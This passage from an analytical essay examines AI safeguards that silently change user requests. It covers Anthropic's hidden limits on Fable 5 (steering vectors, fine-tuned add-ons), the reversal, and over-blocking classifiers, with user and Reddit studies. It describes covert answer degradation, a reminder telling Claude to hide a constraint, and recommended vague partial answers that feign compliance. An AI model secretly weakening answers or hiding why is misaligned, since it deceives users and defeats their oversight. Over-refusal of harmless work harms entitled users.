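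Steering vectors leave the text alone and change the model's calculations while it works. At each layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers. Developers can compare these lists when the model gives detailed advice and when it gives vague advice, and treat the average difference as a direction from detailed to vague. The system then pushes the model in that direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

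Here *h* is the model's normal list of numbers at one layer, *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the steering strength. A small *α* might make an answer slightly vaguer, while a very large one can make it incoherent.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning gives the model a small amount of extra training. One common form leaves a large grid of the model's weights, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

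*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, *B* and *A* together contain only 160,000. A company can therefore keep a small add-on ready and apply it only to flagged requests. The user then gets an answer from what is in effect a different model with the same name.

These methods can do more damage than intended. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in copies of Mythos 5. It compares the behaviour to "answer thrashing", which it had documented in an earlier model. A student whose harmless question triggered such a prototype could have received an answer that was both less detailed and poorly reasoned.

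The version that Anthropic launched didn't increase the model's apparent distress, but that is weak evidence of the quality of answers to people flagged by mistake. The original system card addressed that quality only with an expectation of "minimal behavioral impact" outside frontier development.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Most users therefore faced little risk, but a few could have been badly affected. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the flags, the limits would have affected 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if those organisations sent more of the traffic. The estimate includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it isn't a false positive rate.

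### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic worried about helping other companies build AI systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries, who can easily replace a closed account.

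Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to openly restrict its product. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why the company hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. He called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned" and wrote that he could no longer trust it for his work.

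Ready made the same complaint in more practical terms. When Claude gives bad advice about a training problem, the model may have made a mistake, the user may have left something out, or the problem may have no solution. A developer finds the cause by ruling these out. A hidden limit adds a possible cause that the developer can't rule out, even if Anthropic never applied the limit to that request.

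The hidden limits could also spoil research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that academics would be unable to benchmark the model. A researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at designing training systems might have published a score for the weakened version without knowing it.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several of them:

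- Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. AI would keep advancing, and power would become more concentrated.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy gave much more credibility to the argument that talk of AI safety is hype to justify monopoly.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, suggested that the model would become "a bit dumb" when helping people build AI for Alzheimer's research.

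Howard's argument is the hardest to answer, because making the limits visible doesn't address it. Anthropic can reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other companies', but it also gains commercially when rivals get less help, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more. Neyshabur's example seems exaggerated, because Anthropic aimed the limits at work such as distributed training systems and chip design, which most medical AI projects don't involve. However, Fable 5's separate biology classifier did block a great deal of medical work.

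The policy was also in tension with another part of the system card, where Anthropic assesses the danger of a Claude model undermining research at other major AI developers. That section is about a model acting against its instructions, whereas Anthropic chose this interference and announced it. But an engineer who got a worse answer would have had the same trouble finding out why in either case.

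### The reversal on 10 June

Anthropic first announced the change in statements to journalists. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) credits Wired with the scoop. ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, then posted a longer explanation at 5:56 UTC on 11 June. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (frb1) reproduces it in full.

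Anthropic wrote that hidden safeguards could be "targeted more narrowly, allowing us to ship quickly with very few false positives". People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so its classifier has to cover many more wordings, including harmless ones. But Anthropic concluded that secrecy was "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized "for not getting the balance right." It warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the new classifiers.

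The reasoning is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim about "very few false positives". The company published no error rate for the hidden limits, and users who didn't know they had been flagged couldn't report a mistake. Later evidence suggests the choice was less stark than it seemed in June. By September, the safeguard was visible, and Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. But it gave no figures, and by then it had spent almost three months with the chance to improve the classifier.

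Lambert praised the quick reversal but thought it didn't fully restore trust. Willison welcomed it and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, whom Reece (2026) quotes, still called it "deeply wrong" to restrict harmless research on language models, and complained that the filters often blocked medical questions too.

Replies to the ClaudeDevs announcement were also divided. One developer was pleased that testers could now separate results by the model that produced them. Another wrote, "If I wanted an answer from Opus, I’d ask OPUS", and complained about having to stop the reply, select Fable again and retry.

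### What replaced the hidden limits

Anthropic's revised system card describes three arrangements, depending on how a person uses Claude.

| Where the request comes from | What happens after a flag | What the user or developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | An Opus model answers | A notice naming the model |
| Programming interface (API) | The request stops, unless the developer has set up a fallback | A refusal with the category `frontier_llm`, or a record of the fallback |
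| Some other Claude interfaces | An Opus model answers | A session event, which is an entry in the software's record of the session |

Anthropic warns developers that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the `frontier_llm` category. Developers pay for refusals in this category, even when their work was flagged by mistake.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the apps now label each rerouted answer with the model's name and let users turn off automatic switching. If switching is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. Otherwise, the conversation moves to Opus and stays there until the user switches back. The classifier may then flag the next message too, because the original request is still in the conversation.

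*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded a switch between models as a session event, in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. This is a much weaker notice than a label, because an ordinary programmer would probably never look in the logs. A fallback could therefore count as visible under Anthropic's policy and still go unnoticed.

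### Harmless requests that the visible classifiers flagged

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.03% estimate, which was a share of traffic. A session can include many requests, and it counts if even one is flagged. If every session had ten requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, a rate of about 0.5% per request would affect 5% of sessions.

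Some flags were plainly mistakes. On 10 June, the writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. The same question worked normally a day later. Anthropic had knowingly blocked almost all biology at launch, so the downgrade was predictable, though surely not what it wanted. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

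*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a user who reported on GitHub that his sessions switched to Opus on almost every first message, including one that was just "hello!". Hyrax (2026) identifies him as Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, and says the switch happened in six sessions in a row. He called it "silent", although Anthropic's policy for these classifiers was to tell users.

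Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed text Claude Code sends with every request, such as its instructions and descriptions of the available tools. His explanation fits Anthropic's later statement that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the model's memory. But most people's sessions had no fallback, so something particular to his setup may also have raised the classifier's score. In either case, he had typed only a one-word greeting, so he couldn't solve the problem by rewording it.

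Another GitHub user reported that Fable 5 refused to help edit a résumé for an "Application Security Architect". A résumé for that job has to mention security, just as the analyst's incident report has to mention attacks. A third user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for software that manages laboratories but does no research. These individual complaints are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes that occurred than of how common each one was.

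Independent tests show that the classifiers flagged some kinds of questions far more than others. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The 37.62-point difference comes from refused questions that Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least that share of the test. On Vals AI's overall index of professional work, the same change in scoring lowered the result only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

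A scientist and an accountant could therefore have had very different experiences of the same product. The scientist usually still got a good answer, because Opus 4.8 is a strong model, but might have been paying for Fable 5 while mostly receiving Opus 4.8.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

The classifiers had been running for three days when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it cut off everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

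Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users soon complained on Reddit that the filters were blocking many software tasks, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. The benefit was doubtful, because Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tested could produce the one example of attack code that had caused concern. Anthropic's best defence is that it deliberately blocks some low-risk work to create a safety margin, so that anyone who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous.

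The margin makes later reports of progress harder to interpret. In June and August, Anthropic described harmless requests that fell inside the margin as false positives. In September, the Fable 5.1 system card defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". A classifier is supposed to block requests inside its margin, so harmless requests there apparently no longer count as false positives. According to the same document, Fable 5.1 has a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable. The reported number of false positives could therefore fall even as some harmless security work became harder to do.

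Even so, Anthropic did loosen several restrictions:

- In August came the update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.
- On 1 September, Fable 5.1 began allowing all users to look for security flaws in source code. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the adjusted safeguards as part of Anthropic's response to customers' concerns. Anthropic says the model also produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.
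- On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos through its expanded verification programmes.

These steps don't give a single new trigger rate. An 85% cut in biology-triggered sessions would lower an overall rate of 5% to about 2.9% if biology had caused half of all affected sessions, but only to about 4.6% if it had caused a tenth. The stricter coding classifier from July would then raise the rate again.

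Anthropic still tells people who use Fable 5.2 for routine cybersecurity work to "expect high fallback rates" and doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research. It describes the restricted AI work as a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training systems, chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Requests flagged as this kind of work now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. The description would reassure Ready about his travel app, but a university group that writes software for an experimental chip could still lose access to the stronger model.

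### The cost of fallback on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives AI agents 89 tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic ran it on the model with and without Fable's safeguards, and on the weaker model that takes over after a flag. A full test has 445 attempts, five at each task.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without Fable's safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with its safeguards | 84.3% |
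| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable's classifiers interrupted 20.9% of its attempts, or 93 of the 445, and Opus 4.8 finished those. If the interrupted attempts scored as well as Opus normally does and the rest scored as well as Mythos, the combined result would be

0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% ≈ 86.9%

Fable 5 scored 84.3%, which is 2.6 points lower than the simple mix would give and equivalent to about 12 more failed attempts. The simple mix therefore accounts for only 1.1 of the 3.7 points between Fable and Mythos.

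Some or all of the remaining gap could be due to chance. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the gap (how much it would typically vary by luck) would be about 2.1 points. The true figure is probably somewhat smaller, because all three models faced the same tasks. But differences in computer setup also add noise. When the benchmark's maintainer and Anthropic separately ran GPT-5.5 with the same settings, they got 81% and 83%.

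Another possibility is that the classifiers flagged the tasks on which Mythos is furthest ahead of Opus. Let *f* be the share of attempts flagged, *m* the score Mythos would get on them and *o* the score after Opus takes over. Then

loss = *f*(*m* − *o*)

A loss of 3.7 points with *f* = 0.209 means that *m* − *o* is about 17.7 points. The simple mix uses 5.3, the average difference between the two models over the whole test. Mythos could easily have a bigger lead on security tasks, since Anthropic found it far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing attacks. A lead of 17.7 points on the flagged attempts and about 2 points on the others would still average about 5.3 overall.

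Handing over a task halfway may also do harm. Opus has to continue from files and settings that Fable has already changed, with less time left. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, when a flag interrupts a streamed reply, the next model receives the text written so far but not the first model's private reasoning or unfinished tool requests. If something similar happened in these tests, Opus would sometimes have had to work out why Fable had made a change before continuing.

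Results from another test, Agents' Last Exam, don't suggest that handing a task from Fable to Opus greatly lowers the chance of success. The test consists of long tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of those it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when its safeguards diverted the task to Opus. Opus alone passed 15.8%, so starting with Fable apparently did no harm. But the diverted tasks may have been easier than average, and Opus answered some of them from the beginning.

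The hidden limits are another candidate, which nobody could have identified from the fallback counts. They were still part of Fable 5 when Anthropic published the 84.3% score with the original system card. If they weakened an attempt at a task that involved training a model, the attempt would have scored lower without counting as a fallback. They affected 0.03% of traffic, so they probably made little or no difference to the score.

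Anthropic could tell most of these explanations apart with results it already has, by comparing Mythos and Opus on only the tasks that Fable's classifiers interrupted. If Mythos led by nearly 18 points on those tasks, the choice of tasks would explain the loss. If it led by about 5, Anthropic could run more attempts to see whether the gap persisted. A persistent gap would point to the handover.

Whatever the cause, Mythos beat Opus by 5.3 points on this test, while Fable, which costs twice as much as Opus, beat it by only 1.6. The loss was much smaller for most programming. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Fable scored 80%, Mythos 80.3% and Opus 69.2%. ProgramBench, in which a model has to recreate a program without seeing its source code, is at the other extreme. Anthropic published no separate Fable score for it because the classifiers treat the whole task as cybersecurity.

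## Whether users should be told

A company that secretly changes a legitimate user's request may give that user a worse answer, and it also keeps the user from finding out. The secrecy can do more harm than the change. Companies have some good reasons not to tell users, but most of those reasons better justify a short, carefully worded notice than silence.

### What a user loses by not knowing

Suppose the bank employee who pasted in the customer's email had seen a line under the summary: "We removed one sentence before the model read this email." The summary would still be wrong, but the employee could do any of these things:

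- rephrase the request or put the sentence back
- go elsewhere, which here just means reading the email
- contest the removal, so that the company learns about its filter's mistake
- discount the answer and check with the customer before closing the account

Without the notice, the employee has no reason to do any of them. Trusting the answer less is probably the most valuable, because it takes very little effort and works even if the employee never learns what the filter removed.

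In *The Right to Lie* (1986), an essay on Kant, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a reason to object to secrecy even when it does no damage. People can't agree to or refuse what someone is doing to them if that person hides it. When a service quietly trims a user's text, the user can't choose between accepting the service's limits and leaving, as they could if they saw a block.

Not every silent change is a lie. *The Intent to Deceive* (Chisholm and Feehan, 1977) distinguishes causing a false belief from allowing one to continue. When ChatGPT passed messages to another model, subscribers already believed the model they had picked was answering, and OpenAI let them keep believing it. The old Claude reminder that ended "do not mention this constraint" came closer to causing a false belief, because a user who asked why an answer was evasive might get a made-up reason.

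Only some of these safeguards are paternalistic, though users often call them that. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) defines paternalism as interfering with people's liberty for their own good. OpenAI's router for distressed users fits that definition, but a biology filter doesn't, because it protects other people from the user. To protect others, a company can reasonably refuse to help with a weapon, whatever the user prefers, but that doesn't entitle it to pretend to help. A company that wants to protect the user has to show that the user is better off, which the user can usually judge better than the company, except perhaps in a crisis.

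Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) offers companies a partial defence. Bok thinks a democracy can accept some deceptive practices, such as unmarked police cars, if people can debate them openly in advance. A company could announce that it sometimes changes requests without saying when. Anthropic roughly did this when it disclosed Fable 5's hidden limits in the system card. This is better than saying nothing, as Yahoo did. But users never find out that the company weakened their answer, whereas a driver stopped by an unmarked car knows on the spot and can dispute the ticket.

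### Reasons for silence

A visible block shows an attacker which attempts fail, so a company that tells users about its filter may need a broader one, which will also catch more harmless requests. Social media companies reason similarly. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said platforms believe that transparency helps "bad actors". *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) explains that platforms shadowban users they expect to evade an open ban, for instance by making a new account.

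The argument that notices help attackers is serious when the user may be the attacker. It is much weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker is usually someone else. If a service tells an employee that it deleted a sentence from an email, the person who wrote the email learns nothing. Even in the first case, the service can disclose that it changed the request without identifying the words that caused the change.

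Korsgaard herself would allow some deception here, since she argues that we may lie to a murderer who hides his purpose when he asks where his victim is. But a filter can't limit its deception to such people. In the earlier base-rate example, about 99% of the people it deceived were honest.

A notice can also hurt someone who is already upset. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One professional expected a depressed person to take a refusal as "even the AI doesn't want to help me". One user remembered feeling ashamed the first time a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate.

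Yet the same user preferred plain refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflaged". A plain refusal at least showed her that something she had written had set off the system. The changes of subject made it harder to work out what was happening and, she thought, spoiled the voice that was supposed to support her. Hers is only one account, but it is a good reason to doubt that hiding a safeguard is always kinder.

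The survey also suggests that the distress may fade. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), people rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.49 on average and the long-term effects at 4.07, almost exactly neutral. They rated scenarios that the researchers took from news stories and Reddit posts, mostly about bad experiences, so ordinary refusals may do less harm.

The people Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted better wording and timing. They suggested explaining the chatbot's limits before a conversation becomes personal, much as therapists explain their reporting duties to new patients. They also wanted the chatbot to ask what someone meant before refusing. One user praised the companion app Replika for saying "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." That is kinder than an accusation, but untrue if the real reason is a company rule.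 For its router, OpenAI could have written "A different model is answering this message", which is accurate and doesn't blame anyone or mention distress.

People may also stop reading notices that they see all the time. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for labels that tell people they are talking to an AI. It cites a 2013 study of browser security warnings by Akhawe and Felt, but that study is more encouraging than the citation suggests, because it shows that people heed some warnings. Across more than 25 million warnings, users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing.

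A good filter wouldn't produce many notices anyway. If it flags one message in 2,000, someone who sends 20 messages a day will see a notice about every 100 days. The toxicologist in the earlier example, who gets six refusals a week, might well start ignoring the notices. The company can remedy that by making fewer mistakes. If it hid its interventions instead, the toxicologist would get six altered answers a week without knowing which ones they were.

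HassanNejad's *ReaLLM*, a student project on showing people a chatbot's hidden instructions, points out that users can't verify whether a disclosure is complete, and that a partial one could be worse than none. This applies to notices too. If a service labels every change of model but never mentions deleted sentences, users will take an unlabelled answer to mean that their text was unchanged. A company that announces only some kinds of change should list the kinds it doesn't announce.

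### How many more mistakes a notice is worth

If a visible filter has to be broader than a silent one, legitimate users face a trade-off between more mistakes that they know about and fewer that they don't. Let *v* be the visible filter's false positive rate and *h* the hidden filter's. Let *a* be the average loss from a changed answer and *s* the extra loss from not knowing about the change. The expected loss for each harmless request is

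visible filter: *va*

hidden filter: *h*(*a* + *s*)

The visible filter therefore harms legitimate users less when

*v*/*h* < 1 + *s*/*a*

Anthropic gave no error rates for Fable 5's hidden limits, so suppose that a visible filter makes ten times as many mistakes as they do. The visible filter is still better for legitimate users if *s* is more than nine times *a*.

An engineer might ask for help with a slow training run and get a weakened answer. If she is told, she spends an hour getting help from another model, so *a* is one hour. If she isn't told and spends 16 hours testing the bad advice, *s* is 15 hours, and a visible filter is better even if it makes ten times as many mistakes as a hidden one. If she gives up after four hours, *s* is three hours, and the visible filter is better only if it makes fewer than four times as many mistakes.

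The ratio depends mainly on whether users can spot a bad answer. Someone who asks for a picture of cubes can see if it looks wrong, so *s* is small. The translator whose sanitizer deleted "Disconnect the power" might need ten minutes to restore the sentence if she knew it was missing. If she didn't know, her client could print thousands of dangerous manuals. For her, *s* is so much larger than *a* that a tenfold difference in error rates hardly matters.

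The formula assumes that everyone reads the notice. If only a fraction *p* of users see it, the condition becomes

*v*/*h* < (1 + *s*/*a*) / (1 + (1 − *p*)*s*/*a*)

The right-hand side stays below 1/(1 − *p*) however large *s* is. If half of users see the notice, it can justify less than twice as many mistakes. Justifying ten times as many requires more than 90% of users to see it. A notice in a log that hardly anyone opens is therefore almost no better than silence, and it may come with a broader filter.

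The formula also omits the harm to users whose requests the filter never changes. As Jonathon Ready complained about Fable 5, secret limits make them suspicious of every bad answer. If this suspicion causes a loss of *u* per harmless request, it adds about *u*/(*ha*) to the right-hand side of the original condition. Suppose the hidden filter wrongly changes one harmless request in 10,000, and *u* is a thousandth of *a*. That adds 10, so the visible filter would be better even if it made ten times as many mistakes and *s* were zero. These numbers are invented, but they show how slight suspicion among all users can outweigh a large loss to very few of them.

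Other omissions are harder to put into numbers. The formula doesn't count attacks, so it compares the filters fairly only if both stop the same number. It treats the error rates as fixed, although users can report mistakes they see, which should help the company reduce *v* over time. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, although a company might reasonably prefer many small inconveniences to a few disasters. It also leaves out Korsgaard's objection, which would still apply if secrecy did the user no harm.

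### Experiments with chatbots

The most direct way to estimate *s* would be to rewrite people's questions, tell only some of the people about it, and compare how the two groups fared. Researchers don't seem to have done this. Jahani and colleagues came closest with their experiment on rewritten image prompts, but they didn't tell any group about the rewriting. Most of the evidence concerns refusals, which people can see.

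People dislike refusals, especially those that sound like a judgement. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two models and pick the better reply or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won only 4%. They did better when the request was clearly sensitive and the refusal was detailed and addressed what the person had asked.

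The people in Pasch's data asked their own questions, which makes the result more convincing than one from an artificial task. But the comparison isn't random, because questions that provoke ethical refusals differ from those that provoke technical ones. The result still suggests that "We couldn't process part of this file" would annoy people less than "We removed unsafe content", although a company should use the first message only when it is true.

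Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested replies in a controlled experiment. Each of 480 people read eight questions, with a harmless or harmful motive to imagine for each, and rated the chatbot's replies. For example, someone might imagine being a humorist who wants classic jokes for a coffee-table book. The replies were of five kinds:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
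- a refusal with an offer of related help
- a vague partial answer that didn't admit to leaving anything out
- a full answer

People liked full answers best, whatever motive they imagined. Among the rest, they preferred the vague partial answer, which lowered their opinions less than half as much as a flat refusal did. They preferred it even when rating transparency, although Zheng and colleagues designed these answers to create an "illusion of compliance".

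Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers to keep people safe without frustrating them. This looks like a mistake for legitimate users. The participants rated each reply immediately and never had to use it, so they couldn't discover what was missing. A humorist with a real deadline would eventually notice that the chatbot had supplied no jokes, but a patient who asked about drug interactions might not notice a missing warning. A refusal with an offer of related help is better, because the user gets something and knows that something was withheld. Participants rated this kind of reply between the flat refusal and the vague answer.

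The same problem affects a newer experiment. In February 2026, Nahar, Lee and colleagues, in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. One group in each pair was also given a reason for the refusals, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

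Participants rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones, but were more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal. If people prefer an answer they suspect is wrong to no answer, they will presumably also prefer a changed answer that looks fine. Silent changes will therefore tend to score well on satisfaction, even when they harm users.

Giving a reason for a refusal helped, but only when refusals were rare. On a five-point scale, it raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could easily be due to chance. The same probably applies to notices of changed inputs, which gives companies another reason to keep a visible filter narrow. The benefit might be smaller for safety notices, because the reason given here was a lack of information, which didn't imply that the user had done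 anything wrong.

A company might also worry that a notice on one answer would make people distrust all the others. In this experiment it didn't happen. People who saw two explained refusals gave an average rating of 3.21 across all 18 replies, compared with 3.38 for people who saw none. Replacing two ordinary replies with two that score 1.91 would lower the average by

(2/18) × (3.38 − 1.91) ≈ 0.16

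That accounts for practically the whole difference. Refusals didn't make people trust the other answers more, either.

The length and tone of a notice also matter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a review of this research, reports that people in a 2024 study by Wester, Schrills and colleagues, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, considered brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. Notices should therefore include what the user can do next.

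### Removed posts on Reddit

Reddit is a closer parallel to silent changes. When moderators remove a post, the site doesn't automatically tell the author, who can still see the post on their own profile. Some moderators explain the removal, but many don't.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 people a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts, and 41.8% hadn't noticed the removal until the survey invitation arrived. Without notices, people made up their own theories about how moderation worked. A chatbot user is even less likely to notice a deletion from their prompt, because there is no public page to check.

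About 24% of the respondents thought the removal was fair. People who had noticed the removal themselves were more likely to consider it fair, as were people who had received an explanation. Those who had received an explanation were also slightly more willing to post again. These are correlations, and moderators may explain removals more often when the rule is clear, which would make the removal seem fairer even without an explanation. But the results don't support the idea that people resent a removal less if they find out about it later.

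Other Reddit research compares ways of telling people. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025. They draw on three older theories:

- Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people who lose autonomy tend to disengage.
- Tom Tyler argues that people follow rules more readily when they consider them legitimate and fairly enforced.
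- Jack Brehm argues that people resist threats to their freedom.

Silence can prevent resistance, since people can't resist a limit they haven't noticed. But they can't come to see the limit as fair either.

Zhou and colleagues found that people moderated by a bot were more likely to keep posting within the rules than people who heard from a human moderator or a shared team account. The bots may have handled easier cases, but automatic notices don't seem to discourage people from posting. Longer explanations reduced resistance to routine removals but could backfire after serious violations. A short notice may therefore work better than a long explanation when a filter mistakes a request for weapons research.

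Some findings about social media carry over less well to chatbots because they concern bystanders, and conversations with chatbots are usually private. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) found that Reddit users who saw explanations addressed to other people posted more afterwards. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) cites an experiment by Sasse and Grossklags in which bystanders judged silently deleting sexist content to be less fair than leaving it visible and arguing against it.

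### Choosing a form of notice

A notice is most useful if it reaches the user before they rely on the answer. The common forms of notice differ a good deal in when they reach the user.

| Form | Who sees it, and when | What it lets the user do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner or label | The user, with the answer | Discount the answer, rephrase or go elsewhere | People may stop reading it |
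| Data field | The developer's software, with the answer | Nothing, unless the app displays it | Most users never see it |
| Answer on request | A user who asks | Discount an answer they already doubt | The user must first suspect a change |
| Marked-up text | The user, before the model answers | Restore the words or cancel the request | It takes time and shows what the filter caught |
| Appeal | The user, after the change | Contest the decision | It comes too late for an urgent answer |

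A banner is the best default for a chat app, because it costs the company little and needs no effort from the user. It should at least show whether the system deleted text or changed models, because users should check the original after a deletion but may want to try again later if a weaker model wrote the answer.

A data field works well for developers, who can count how often it appears, but their apps may never show it to users. Gausen and colleagues criticize on-screen labels for AI systems for a similar reason, since a business that builds on someone else's model can leave them out. They want models to identify themselves as AI whenever a user asks, because that doesn't depend on how a business designs its app. In their tests, many models did so under ordinary conditions but much less often when playing a role, and instructions to hide that they are AI could suppress the answer almost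 completely.

Telling users only when they ask is even less reliable for changed inputs than for disclosing that a model is an AI. Developers can train a model to say that it is an AI, which is always true. But a model that received a trimmed email might tell a bank employee, in good faith, that it had summarised the whole email. To answer correctly, the model would need a list of changes from the sanitizer, and the company could just as easily show that list to the user.

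Marked-up text gives the user the most control. *Rescriber* (2024) describes a browser extension that highlights personal details in a ChatGPT prompt before the user sends it. The user chooses which to replace, and the extension puts the originals back into ChatGPT's reply. A sanitizer could similarly cross out "Please ignore my previous instructions and keep it open" and ask the bank employee to approve the deletion. The employee would immediately see that the sentence was the reason for the email.

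A large experiment on Reddit suggests that people do respond to this kind of early warning. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 communities to write posts with or without a tool that pointed out broken rules as they typed. The tool reduced automatic removals by 34.9%. People submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number still standing after 72 hours rose by 5.8%, which means that a submitted post was about 22% more likely to survive:

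1.058 / 0.87 ≈ 1.22

Some of the people who gave up may have had good posts. Reddit's rules were also easy to explain. For example, one required a title to end with a question mark. An AI classifier's decisions often can't be explained that simply, so users might not know how to fix a flagged prompt. Marked-up text avoids part of this problem because the user only has to decide whether the deletion is harmless.

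However, a company can't always let the user restore the text. With Rescriber, people are protecting their own privacy, so the choice should be theirs. But if the text was removed as a possible injection, the user might restore a real attack. That risk is small if the chatbot can only write a summary, so the employee should be able to overrule the sanitizer. If an agent can move money, the company could show the deletion but require a second person to approve restoring it. An agent that reads dozens of pages would also need to collect its deletions into one list, since few people would approve them one at a time.

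An appeal is the best way to correct a repeated mistake, such as a flag on an account, but users can appeal only if they have been told about the change. Companies may fear that appeals would overwhelm their staff. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a way to reduce this workload on r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. It randomly assigned banned users to either the usual process or one that asked them for more information before a moderator read their appeal. Many users in the second group dropped out, so moderators read only about 30% of that group's appeals, but they granted roughly as many as in the first group.

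Extra questions could also deter honest people who are busy or write poorly, so a similar number of successful appeals doesn't prove that nobody lost out. Even a short form is probably too much trouble for a single altered answer. A "This was a mistake" button beside the notice would give the company an example to review, and the user could restore the text or try another service without waiting for a reply.

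## What law and company rules require

No EU or US federal law specifically requires an AI company to tell users that it changed a prompt. Several general laws might require it, depending on what the company changed, who was using the service and what that person can prove. The closest law is a European rule written mainly for social media.

### A hidden restriction on X

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that transmit, store or search for other people's information. Article 14 requires them to explain in their terms and conditions how they restrict what users provide, including by algorithm. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a provider to give the affected user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their content as illegal or against its terms. The statement must cover what the provider did and for how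 long, the facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

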